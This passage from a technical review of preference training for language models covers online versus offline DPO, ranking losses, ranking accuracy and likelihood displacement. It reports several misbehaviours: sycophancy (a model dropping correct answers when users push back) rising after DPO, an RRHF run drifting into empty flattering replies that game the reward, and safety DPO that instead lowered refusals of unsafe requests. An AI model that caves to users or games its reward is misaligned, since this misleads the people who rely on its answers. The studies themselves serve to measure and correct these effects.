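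*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a much larger gap on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, a version of GRPO reached 58.0% and offline DPO reached 49.1%. Li attributes about 9 points to online training and only about 1 point to the choice of loss. This division is doubtful because the two runs used different losses as well as different data. Scores for the 20 DPO variants in the same paper range from 38.2% to 53.9%, although only the worst differed significantly from standard DPO.

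The gap also disappeared on MATH, a harder test, where GRPO scored 26.6% and DPO 26.5%. Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mostly on the trained task and where the answer's format affects the score. Li did no online runs with the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so the study does not show whether the advantage lasts at larger sizes.

### Fresh answers and their labels

New answers can help even without labels. Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) trains on stored pairs as DPO does, but adds a KL penalty estimated from unlabelled answers sampled during training. On Reddit summaries, it raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's win rate from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4%, and a 2.8-billion-parameter model's from 44.4% to 50.5%. It also cut the KL divergence by 40% and 29% respectively. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those published for PPO on the task,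 which may mean that scoring the new answers helps further.

New labels can also do harm if they lead to the over-optimisation described earlier. *CroCo* (2026) compared offline and online DPO on Danish tasks with EuroLLM-9B. Offline DPO improved the average by about 0.6 points and held the gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. The paper attributes online DPO's weaker result to a feedback loop with the external reward model, though a difference this small could have other causes.

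The choice of prompts and labels can matter more than whether the answers are new. When Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO only on chat prompts, with labels from a reward model, Math500 accuracy fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. Training on both chat prompts and mathematics problems with checked answers raised it to 57.3%, and the AlpacaEval 2 win rate reached 65.6%. These runs changed the prompts and the labels together, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels.

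### What fresh answers cost

Online training has to generate and judge answers throughout the run. In Li's experiments, GRPO took about six times as long as SFT on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO used 46 times the computing resources of offline training and did slightly worse than the best offline methods. Online DPO needs only two answers per prompt for each update, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger groups. Refreshing the answers less often also saves time, because many machines can generate and judge them in parallel while training continues. Selecting prompts before generating answers, as Zhang and colleagues do with DOTA, further reduces the computing resources needed.

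Producing stored answers can also take a lot of computation. For the open model family Apertus 1.5, developers had 24 models answer about 260,000 prompts, which produced 6.2 million answers for a judge to score. Unlike fresh samples, these answers can be reused in several training runs. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) compares offline DPO, online DPO and combinations of the two on an intermediate version of the 8-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 49.3 on held-out benchmarks after SFT, 50.8 after offline DPO and 52.0 after online DPO. Offline followed by online DPO gave 53.5, and mixing both kinds of data gave 53.8. The offline pairs came from other models, so the offline and online runs differ in which models wrote the answers as well as in when the answers were written.

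The developers used only online DPO for the final 8-billion-parameter model, because mixing in stored pairs no longer helped once they had the final SFT versions. The best online settings from the smaller model shortened an earlier 70-billion-parameter version's answers from 280 to 160 tokens and lowered its coding score from 60.5 to 44.3. In the new 70-billion-parameter model, an earlier reinforcement learning stage had also shortened the answers. Offline DPO lengthened them again and scored 56.1 on average, slightly above online DPO's 55.5. The final recipe for the 70-billion-parameter model runs offline DPO first, to restore answer length, and then online DPO.

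## Teaching a model to rank candidate answers

A preference pair ranks two answers, so it seems reasonable to expect a model trained on many pairs to rank answers well. Whether it does depends on how ranking is defined, because a language model can order two answers in several ways, which can give different results.

### Three ways to rank with one model

The simplest way to tell how a policy ranks two answers is to compare the probabilities it gives them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines ranking accuracy as the share of preference pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as probable under the policy as the rejected one.

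Developers can also compare implicit rewards, which rank an answer higher if its log-probability has risen more, or fallen less, during training, even if the policy is still more likely to generate the other answer. A third option is to put both answers in a prompt and have the model write which is better. This written judgement may not match either of the other two rankings.

In the pair worked through for DPO, the reference model's log-probabilities were −40 for the chosen answer and −35 for the rejected one. Partway through training, the policy's were −40.5 and −38.5. If the answers have 50 and 35 tokens, the same policy gives these scores:

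| Score | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Higher-ranked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −40.5 | −38.5 | Rejected |
| Log-probability per token | −0.81 | −1.10 | Chosen |
| Implicit reward, with β at 0.1 | −0.05 | −0.35 | Chosen |

Researchers often use the per-token score because each additional token lowers an answer's total probability, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. Chen and colleagues report both versions but warn that it is unclear how to sample from the per-token scores, so a ranking based on them may poorly reflect what the model writes. They also prefer policy probabilities to implicit rewards because a deployed model samples from the policy, not from its ratio to the reference model.

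DPO directly trains only the ranking by implicit reward. This changes the policy's probabilities, but the loss does not require the preferred answer to end up more probable than the rejected one. Ordinary preference pairs contain no examples of written judgements.

### SLiC and RRHF

Two methods from 2023 train the ranking by probability itself. Sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) requires the chosen answer's log-probability to exceed the rejected one's by a margin δ. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, applied it to human preferences with the loss

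L_SLiC = max(0, δ − log π(y_c | x) + log π(y_r | x)) − λ · log π(y_t | x)

The last term is an SFT loss on a target answer y_t. It keeps the policy close to its starting point, so SLiC needs no reference model in memory. Raheja and Pochhi's general formula includes a reference model in SLiC, but the original loss does not.

With δ = 1, the first term for the example pair is 6 before training, 3 at the intermediate stage above, and 0 once the log-probabilities reach −42 and −45. The term is below δ exactly when the policy ranks the pair correctly, regardless of its starting log-probabilities.

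Zhao and colleagues used SLiC to train a 770-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They trained it on either the stored human comparisons or new pairs, made by sampling eight summaries per post and having a trained judge model rank them. The judge preferred the SFT model's summaries to human-written ones 45% of the time. SLiC raised this to 83% with the stored comparisons and 86% with the new pairs, while further SFT on the best of the eight samples raised it to 65%. These figures may overstate SLiC's gains because the judge had also labelled the new pairs, but human raters also preferred SLiC. On 100 posts, they picked its summary as the best of four 73% of the time, and the summary from further SFT 5% of the time.

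People also preferred the SLiC model's summaries to those of Stiennon and colleagues' 6-billion-parameter PPO model in 66% of comparisons. The SLiC summaries were slightly longer (37 words against 33), and the two models were about equal after correcting for length. Another problem with training on the stored comparisons was that the summaries kept getting longer as training went on.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, rank several answers at once. Their method scores each answer by its log-probability per token, p, and adds a penalty for every pair in the wrong order:

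L_rank = sum of max(0, p_i − p_j) over all pairs in which answer j has the higher reward

The ranking loss has no margin, so a pair stops contributing once the two scores are equal. The full loss adds an SFT term on the answer with the highest reward. The answers can come from any source. In the main experiments, each prompt had six answers, four sampled from the starting model and two taken from the dataset, giving 15 pairs.

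On a public dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, the method raised the average reward of Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, from −1.18 to −1.03. Without the ranking term, which leaves only SFT on the best answers, the average rose only to −1.14, so most of the gain came from the comparisons. Yuan and colleagues also found that the trained model's average reward was usually close to the average for the best answer to each training prompt. They conclude that the method teaches a model to produce in one attempt roughly what it would otherwise get by sampling several answers and keeping the best.

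When the model sampled new answers during training, the reward rose quickly to 0.34, but the model wrote friendly, empty replies that thanked the user and offered more help. Adding a KL penalty largely fixed this but required loading a reference model. The reward then settled at −0.86.

### Ranking a whole list

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from two answers to any number. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which someone picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those left, and so on. For answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of the full order is

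P(y₁ over y₂ over … over y_k) = product over i from 1 to k − 1 of exp(r_i) / [exp(r_i) + exp(r_{i+1}) + … + exp(r_k)]

Suppose three answers have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The probability of picking the best one first is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67. The probability of then picking the second is 2.72 / (2.72 + 1) = 0.73. The correct order therefore has a probability of 0.49, and the reverse order has a probability of 0.02.

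Splitting the ranking into three separate pairs gives a slightly different result. If the pairs were independent Bradley–Terry choices, the probability of getting all three right would be 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.88 = 0.47, and 13% of the time the choices would form a cycle, which is impossible in a ranking. This is one reason to expect that a loss function over whole lists would use the data more efficiently.

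Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) uses the same series of choices. *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023) describes it as contrasting the best answer with all the others, removing it, and repeating until no candidates remain. The Plackett–Luce model usually gives each item in a fixed set its own score and combines many rankings of that set. PRO instead learns one general preference from rankings that each contain different answers. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) gives the ranking part of its loss as

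L = −sum over k from 1 to n − 1 of log [exp(s_k / T_kk) / (sum over i from k to n of exp(s_i / T_ki))]

Here s_i is the policy's log-probability for answer i, which some versions divide by length. If every temperature T were 1, this would be the Plackett–Luce loss with log-probabilities as rewards. PRO sets T_ki to 1 / (r_k − r_i), so the reward gap between two answers affects how strongly the loss contrasts them. The best remaining answer gets the smallest of the temperatures in its contrast. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reverses the subtraction, which would make these temperatures negative. PRO also adds an SFT term on the top answer.

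Listwise Preference Optimization (LiPO), which Google researchers introduced in 2024, borrows from learning to rank, the field that orders search results and the documents in RAG systems. It brings back the reference model by scoring answers with implicit rewards. Its best-known version adds up the DPO loss over all pairs in the list, but gives each pair a weight:

weight = |G_i − G_j| · |1/log(1 + rank_i) − 1/log(1 + rank_j)|

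G increases with an answer's label, and an answer's rank is its current position when the answers are ordered by implicit reward. For the same difference in G, the penalty for confusing first and second place is 2.8 times the penalty for confusing second and third. This weighting suits a system that shows the user only one answer.

The measured benefit of whole lists over pairs is small so far. In *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2026) compared ordinary DPO with a Plackett–Luce version that uses implicit rewards as r. They trained both on rankings of five answers for the same number of steps. They then used Spearman correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and averages 0 for random orders, to measure how well the policy's order matched the labelled order. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, the correlation rose from 0.439 before training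 to 0.448 with pairs and 0.453 with whole lists. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, it rose from 0.03 to 0.10 with pairs and 0.11 with whole lists.

Haldar and colleagues' own method, f-RPO, improved the ranking more. It treats higher-ranked answers as samples from one distribution and lower-ranked answers as samples from another, and trains the implicit reward to separate the two. The correlations reached 0.486 for the larger model and 0.165 for the smaller one.

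### How well tuned models ranked answers in 2024

Chen and colleagues tested 16 open models on 1,000 examples from each of six preference datasets. The preference-tuned models included Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT, Zephyr 7B DPO and Tülu 2 DPO 7B. Most of them ranked fewer than 60% of examples correctly. Guessing would get 50% right on datasets with two answers per prompt. For the two datasets with more than two answers per prompt, the test counted a ranking as correct only if the whole order matched. Guessing the order of UltraFeedback's four answers succeeds about 4% of the time, so a score below 60% is weaker evidence of poor ranking on that dataset.

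Models that had not yet been trained on preferences also ranked candidate answers poorly, except on one synthetic dataset. Fine-tuning several of them on the chosen answers did not help much.

The researchers also calculated how well a model would rank if it optimised the DPO or RLHF objective perfectly. If a share α of people prefer the chosen answer, the optimal policy π* satisfies

π*(y_c | x) / π*(y_r | x) = [π_ref(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_r | x)] · [α / (1 − α)]^(1/β)

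The optimum ranks a pair correctly when this ratio is above 1, and the idealised ranking accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. This accuracy can be below 100% because the reference model's preference outweighs a weak human preference in some pairs. The table compares the idealised accuracy with the measured accuracy on a dataset where several people judged each pair. The idealised values are medians over a range of β, and all figures are percentages.

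| Model | Measured, total probability | Idealised | Measured, per token | Idealised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42 | 99 | 54 | 98 |
| Tülu 2 DPO 7B | 42 | 99 | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40 | 93 | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40 | 99 | 53 | 97 |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Answer length probably explains much of the difference between the two measured columns, because people often prefer longer answers, and longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities.

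These gaps are only a rough measure of how badly the training methods work. The idealised accuracy assumes perfect training on the test pairs, whereas the real models were trained on other data. The idealised accuracy can also be distorted when there are few raters. If they all agreed, the calculation treated the preference as almost certain, although a few raters are also likely to agree when the preference is only moderate.

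Chen and colleagues avoided these problems by training GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on a public dataset of human comparisons and tracking 1,000 of the training pairs. Pythia's loss fell steadily, but when its validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had initially ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit. Most of the decrease in loss came from widening the gap between the two answers in pairs the model already ranked correctly.

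The DPO gradient helps explain this. Its weight w is initially the same for all pairs, so early training does not concentrate on the wrongly ranked ones.

### When a falling loss corrects the order

Chen and colleagues give an exact condition for a single pair. Let c be the log of the reference model's probability for the rejected answer divided by its probability for the chosen one. A positive c means that the reference model favours the rejected answer. Let m be the policy's log-probability for the chosen answer minus its log-probability for the rejected one. The DPO loss is then

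L_DPO = −log sigmoid(β · (m + c))

The policy ranks the pair correctly when m is at least zero. Since the loss falls as m rises, this happens exactly when

L_DPO ≤ −log sigmoid(β · c)

In the worked pair, c is 5 and β is 0.1, so the threshold is −log sigmoid(0.5) = 0.474. At a loss of 0.554, the policy still ranks the pair wrongly, and at 0.371 it ranks the pair correctly. The threshold drops quickly as c grows:

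| c | Loss at which the ranking becomes correct, with β at 0.1 |
|---|---|
| −5 | 0.974 |
| 0 | 0.693 |
| 5 | 0.474 |
| 20 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 0.007 |

Every pair starts at a loss of 0.693, so the model ranks the pairs in the first two rows correctly from the beginning. When c is 50, the loss must fall almost to zero before the model ranks the pair correctly. Values of c this large are plausible for long answers, where small differences per token add up. The pairs that Chen and colleagues identified as hard to learn were much longer than the easy ones.

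The theorem identifies the hard pairs before training, using only the reference model's probabilities, but it does not prove that training cannot reach the threshold. A smaller β raises the threshold (to 0.668 for the worked pair if β is 0.01), but the policy still has to shift the difference between the two log-probabilities by 5.

IPO has a related limit because its loss is lowest at a fixed change in that difference. When β is 0.1, the target change is 5, so a perfect fit to the pair in the worked example makes the two answers equally likely. If c were larger than 5, a policy with an IPO loss of zero would still rank the pair wrongly.

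In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) raise a different objection, which also applies to rankings by implicit reward. They prove that a loss close to its minimum does not guarantee a correct ranking. Suppose the data is one pair of answers so alike that no version of the model can separate their scores by more than 0.01. With β at 1, the best possible model has a loss of 0.688 and ranks the pair correctly. A model that scores the answers equally has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but its ranking error is 100% because the paper counts ties as wrong.

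This is a worst case. The order of two nearly identical answers hardly matters, and the proof does not show how often DPO misranks answers that clearly differ.

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is to subtract a margin γ from the score gap before applying the loss, as SimPO does. With γ and β at 1, every wrongly ranked pair then has a loss of at least 1.31 instead of 0.693, so fewer pairs can be wrongly ranked at a given average loss. The guarantee weakens if the model cannot separate the scores by the full margin. They therefore use a smaller margin for answers with similar meanings, measuring the similarity with a separate text-embedding model.

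They tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. DPO correctly ranked 77% of pairs with clearly different answers, 72% of pairs with more similar answers, and 59% of the most similar fifth. The adaptive margin raised these figures to 79%, 73% and 70%. The paper defines DPO's score as the implicit reward, so these figures can't be compared directly with Chen and colleagues' ranking accuracies.

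### Does better ranking mean better answers?

Most users see only what the model writes, not how it ranks answers. A model can also write well without giving the stored answers the right probabilities. An answer's probability depends on its length and wording as well as its quality, so a good answer in unusual words may be less likely than a mediocre one in common words. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of model quality. They note that a model could classify preference pairs very well and still write poor text.

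Yuan and colleagues' results support this distinction. When answers were ranked by probability per token, Alpaca ordered 45% of test pairs correctly before preference training, 46% after PPO and 62% after RRHF. Although PPO barely changed the ranking, people judged its answers about as good as RRHF's, preferring RRHF in 27 cases and PPO in 25, with 48 ties.

Haldar and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared two versions of f-RPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The version that ranked slightly more pairs correctly (56.6% against 55.4%) won less often against the starting model (70% against 81%).

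Ranking accuracy and answer quality are still related during part of training. Chen and colleagues tracked both while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO, with GPT-4 judging 500 of the model's answers at each stage. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to those of the reference model. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling then, so the usual check for overfitting would have missed the decline.

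They then varied the reference model's influence by multiplying c in the loss by a number γ between 0 and 2. A γ of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 0 removes the reference model. The two measures moved together more closely when γ was larger. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the stored answers too far apart damages writing abilities the model acquired in pretraining. They suggest that developers could use the point where the two measures diverge to decide when to add fresh answers from the current policy. These experiments used one fairly small model and one dataset, so the measures may diverge at a different point for other models.

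Ranking accuracy remains useful for monitoring training because it takes little computation. It requires only the probabilities of stored answers, whereas a win rate requires new answers and a judge. *AMaPO* (2025) uses it this way and describes it as a predictor of performance within a certain range of KL divergence, although Chen and colleagues measured distance in the model's weights instead. *AMaPO* also treats the score gap in most DPO-style losses as having the same sign as the gap in policy probability. The worked pair shows that this is not always true for DPO's implicit rewards.

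### Picking the best of several answers

A system that generates several answers, perhaps one with retrieved documents and one without, has to choose which to show. Choosing the best answer is harder than ranking pairs because it must be better than every alternative.

Haldar and colleagues measured how well a policy's own probabilities rank candidate answers. For each prompt, they collected answers from five models of varying ability, scored them with a reward model, and kept the prompt only if the scores were clearly separated. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on 369 test prompts. The model ranks answers by log-probability per token, and all figures are percentages.

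| Ranking by | Pairs in the right order | Best of five identified | Full order correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 20.0 | 0.8 |
| Model before preference training | 67.9 | 29.3 | 3.0 |
| After DPO with Plackett–Luce | 68.5 | 30.5 | 4.4 |
| After f-RPO, reverse KL version | 69.8 | 29.8 | 5.1 |
| After f-RPO, total variation version | 70.0 | 28.4 | 4.8 |

The model ordered more than two-thirds of pairs correctly but found the best answer less than a third of the time. Its correct comparisons may mostly have involved weak answers that were easy to spot. For example, a scorer that always ranks the top three of five answers above the bottom two, but orders each group at random, gets 80% of pairs right and finds the best answer 33% of the time.

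Preference training hardly improved the choice of the best answer. With 369 prompts, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, larger than any of the changes in that column. The smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model had more room to improve. It started at 20.3%, no better than guessing, and reached 27.3% with the reverse KL version of f-RPO. The labels came from a reward model, so the test measures agreement with that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

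Models trained to judge rank answers more accurately than a policy's probabilities do. On the pairs where Alpaca reached 62% after RRHF training, the reward model that supplied its training labels reached 68%. Zhao and colleagues compared two judges, each with 11 billion parameters. One read a single summary and wrote "Good" or "Bad", and the probability of "Good" served as its score. The other read two summaries and wrote "A" or "B". The first matched 71.3% of human choices and the second 73.2%. The second judge was trained directly to write a judgement, which ordinary preference training does not do.

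To choose among eight summaries, Zhao and colleagues used the second judge in a knockout tournament of seven comparisons over three rounds. If each comparison had an independent 73% chance of being right, the best summary would win 39% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Even with imperfect choices, further SFT on the tournament winners raised the SFT model's win rate against human-written summaries from 45% to 65%, and SFT on the first judge's top picks raised it to 63%.

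RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, mainly tests whether reward models can pick the one good answer out of four. Its developers report that models score about 20 points lower on average than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs. The format alone could account for much of the drop. A reward model that ranks the good answer above each bad one 90% of the time would pick it out of four only 73% of the time if its errors were independent. The new benchmark also uses harder material, so the drop can't be attributed to the extra candidates alone.

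## What else changes in the model

A preference loss depends on the gap between two answers, so much else about the model can change during training. Chosen answers can become less likely. The model can also pick up traits of the models that wrote its data, write longer answers, or give nearly the same answer every time.

### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss can improve while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as in the example pair worked through earlier. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability goes to answers that mean the same as the chosen one, but some of that probability may go to answers that mean the opposite.

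In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect in a nearly minimal setting. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token that agreed or disagreed with it. After a short SFT pass on the chosen tokens, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

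| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |

In the last row, the probability moved to another spelling of the same word, which is harmless. In the first two rows, training a model to prefer "No" made it more likely to answer "Yes". Earlier papers attributed the effect to limited model capacity, long answers, conflicts between training examples or the SFT stage. None of these is necessary, since the effect appeared with one prompt and one-token answers, and in models that had skipped SFT.

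### Why similar answers cause it

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its internal, or hidden, representation of the text and that token's vector. When the chosen and rejected responses are each one token long, DPO moves the hidden representation in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out.

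The example below uses invented two-coordinate vectors whose first coordinate represents negation. "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, 0.7), and each step moves the representation by that amount.

| Token | Vector | Change in score per step | Probability before | After five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | (1, 0.5) | +0.15 | 85% | 53% |
| Never (rejected) | (1.2, −0.2) | −0.38 | 5% | 0.2% |
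| Yes | (−1, 0.5) | +0.55 | 10% | 46% |

The odds of "No" over "Never" rise from 17 to about 240, so the loss falls. But "Yes" gains the most, because the direction of the update is almost unrelated to negation.

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score. Let H_c be the sum of the hidden representations at every position in the chosen answer, and H_r the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

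CHES = H_c · H_r − |H_c|²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. Researchers tested this by ranking the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, taking groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking, and training a model on each group. The order of the scores matched the order of the falls exactly, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, which an earlier paper had suggested as a warning sign, did not predict the falls.

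*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows, for a simplified policy, that a DPO step makes an answer more likely when it wins more comparisons than the model's implicit rewards predict, and less likely when it wins fewer. Raheja and Pochhi attribute displacement to a gradient that is larger for the rejected answer than for the chosen one. But their formula uses log-probabilities, and the gradients with respect to those are equal in size. The gradient with respect to the probability itself is larger for the rejected answer when the chosen answer is more likely.

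### When safety training reduces refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to each unsafe prompt in SORRY-Bench. A judge model ranked refusals above compliant answers, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

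The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. These pairs resemble "No" over "Never". Both refusals lost probability, and part of it went to compliance. Sampling answers from the model being trained does not prevent this and may make it worse, since a model's own two answers tend to be alike.

The remedy was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. DPO on these pairs raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate fell again. Adding an SFT term on the chosen answer also prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. The drawback of filtering is that it discards at least 85% of the data, although DPO on a separate set of more varied answers with human labels caused no displacement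 without filtering.

The experiment used narrow data on models that were already fairly safe. Razin and colleagues note that direct preference training usually improves general instruction following, so displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

### DPO-Shift and later remedies

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, change the loss instead of the data. They multiply the rejected answer's implicit reward by a number f, usually a little below 1:

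L = −log sigmoid(h(y_c) − f · h(y_r))

In ordinary DPO, the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses stays the same if both rewards fall by 1. If the rejected response's reward is first multiplied by a factor f of 0.9, the same fall shrinks the gap by 0.1 and raises the loss, so training discourages it. In an experiment with f at 1.05, where a shared fall lowers the loss, the model soon produced unreadable text.

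The drawback is a smaller margin between the two answers, because training now gives less weight to lowering the rejected answer's probability. In the team's analysis of a single training step on UltraFeedback, the change favoured the chosen answer's probability in 71% of test pairs and reduced the margin in 82%.

The method clearly reduces displacement. With f at 0.95, the trained model gave the tokens of held-out chosen answers a typical probability of 22%, compared with 5% after DPO. Its effect on the quality of new answers is much less clear. On MT-Bench, a conversation test judged by GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.74 with f at 0.9 and 6.12 with f at 0.5. Only 7 of the 16 settings beat DPO on that model, and only 3 did on Qwen 2 7B. With f at 0.95, Llama scored lower than it did after DPO and Qwen scored the same, so a fourfold increase in the token probability of chosen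 answers made little difference to general chat.

Researchers have continued to propose fixes:

- *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that the chosen answer's probability first rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected one's falls throughout. It proposes a two-level training problem to prevent the decline.
- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence behind DPO with other measures of distance.
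- *ACPO* (2026), for models that also process images, puts most of the training pressure on the rejected answer. The chosen answer's implicit reward stayed steady, whereas under DPO it declined after about 1,000 steps.
- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) handles pairs that suit a margin loss badly. It tests small changes to the model and favours those that make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

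### Sycophancy from data that contains none

Sycophancy means putting agreement with the user ahead of accuracy. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one form of it to the preference stage of Olmo 3 7B. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed. The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

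The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final reinforcement learning stage. Yet the roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained no example of the behaviour. Only 4% were multi-turn conversations, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. In those, the user usually asked the model to update something it had missed, and both answers included the update.

The data did not favor agreement in general either. A language model classified 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones as endorsing the user's stated view. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen just 10.6% of the time.

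The source was the difference between the models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, which followed the size rule from delta learning, Qwen3 32B wrote every chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B wrote every rejected one. DPO on this half alone gave a rate of 38.1% (the paper's main text says 35%), compared with 21.1% for the half in which GPT-4.1 picked answers from a pool of 23 models.

To test the explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models on answers from different teacher pairs. They compared each student's rate with the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chosen teacher's rate to the rejected teacher's. This log-ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. The table shows some of the results, with rates in percent. The student started at 12.5%.

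| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 3.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 0.9 | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | 0.6 | 22.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | 0.5 | 17.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | 0.1 | 21.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | −0.5 | 11.9 |
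| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | −3.1 | 0.6 |

A ratio makes sense here for a mathematical reason. Suppose teacher C writes every chosen answer and teacher R every rejected one. Given two unlabelled answers A and B, the odds that A is the chosen one are

[p_C(A) / p_R(A)] / [p_C(B) / p_R(B)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of log[p_C(y) / p_R(y)], so the best-fitting reward measures how much more typical an answer is of one teacher than of the other. Training on it can push the student further than either teacher, and the student in the first row ended up almost three times as sycophantic as its more sycophantic teacher. The data contains no arguments with users, so how the trait carries over to them depends on how the network generalises, which the formula does not explain.

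Larger models are often more sycophantic, so the size gap between teachers could be the real cause. The OLMo 2 results count against this because the smaller teacher is more sycophantic there, and the student's rate of sycophancy rose when that teacher wrote the chosen answers. The Llama 3.2 row fits less well, because the student's rate rose a lot even though the two teachers were nearly equal.

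Swapping the Qwen3 labels cut the rate to 0.6%, but it is not a remedy, because accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56.3% after SFT to 39.3%. Much of the drop came from wordy answers that hit the length limit.

### Testing the loss and the filters

Blank and colleagues also held the data fixed and changed the loss. SFT on the chosen answers raised the rate to 21.3%, less than half of DPO's increase. Six other losses that use both chosen and rejected answers (KTO, IPO, ORPO, SimPO and two versions of Anchored Preference Optimization) gave 32.4% to 44.5%, all above DPO's 31.6%. Some of these figures are unreliable, because the model with the highest rate gave no readable answer to almost half of the challenges, and the IPO model gave none to 27%. Still, the comparison separates the effect of the data from that of the loss. The teachers determine which trait the data carries, and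 contrasting their answers amplifies that trait much more than imitating the chosen ones does.

Filtering the preference pairs barely helped. The team ranked pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers, measured inside the network, matched the change DPO had made to the model. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 pairs by this method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 did not reduce sycophancy. When the team instead selected the 25,000 pairs that should teach sycophancy most strongly, its rate was less than 3 points higher than with a random selection.

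Training on random subsets of the size-rule pairs gave a rate of 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. Each pair seems to contribute a little, so a filter has to remove most of the data to have much effect.

DPO does not always increase sycophancy. Tülu 3's sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% after SFT to 7.0% after DPO on preference pairs that a judge chose from many models' answers. When Blank and colleagues instead used pairs that preferred Qwen3 32B's answers to Qwen3 0.6B's, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend having a judge choose from the answers of a large pool of models, or using teachers with similar levels of sycophancy.

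The result also depends on the kind of challenge. DPO made Olmo 3 yield more often to vaguer objections. When the user named a specific wrong option, the model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after, but the high initial rate left little room for an increase.

### Longer answers

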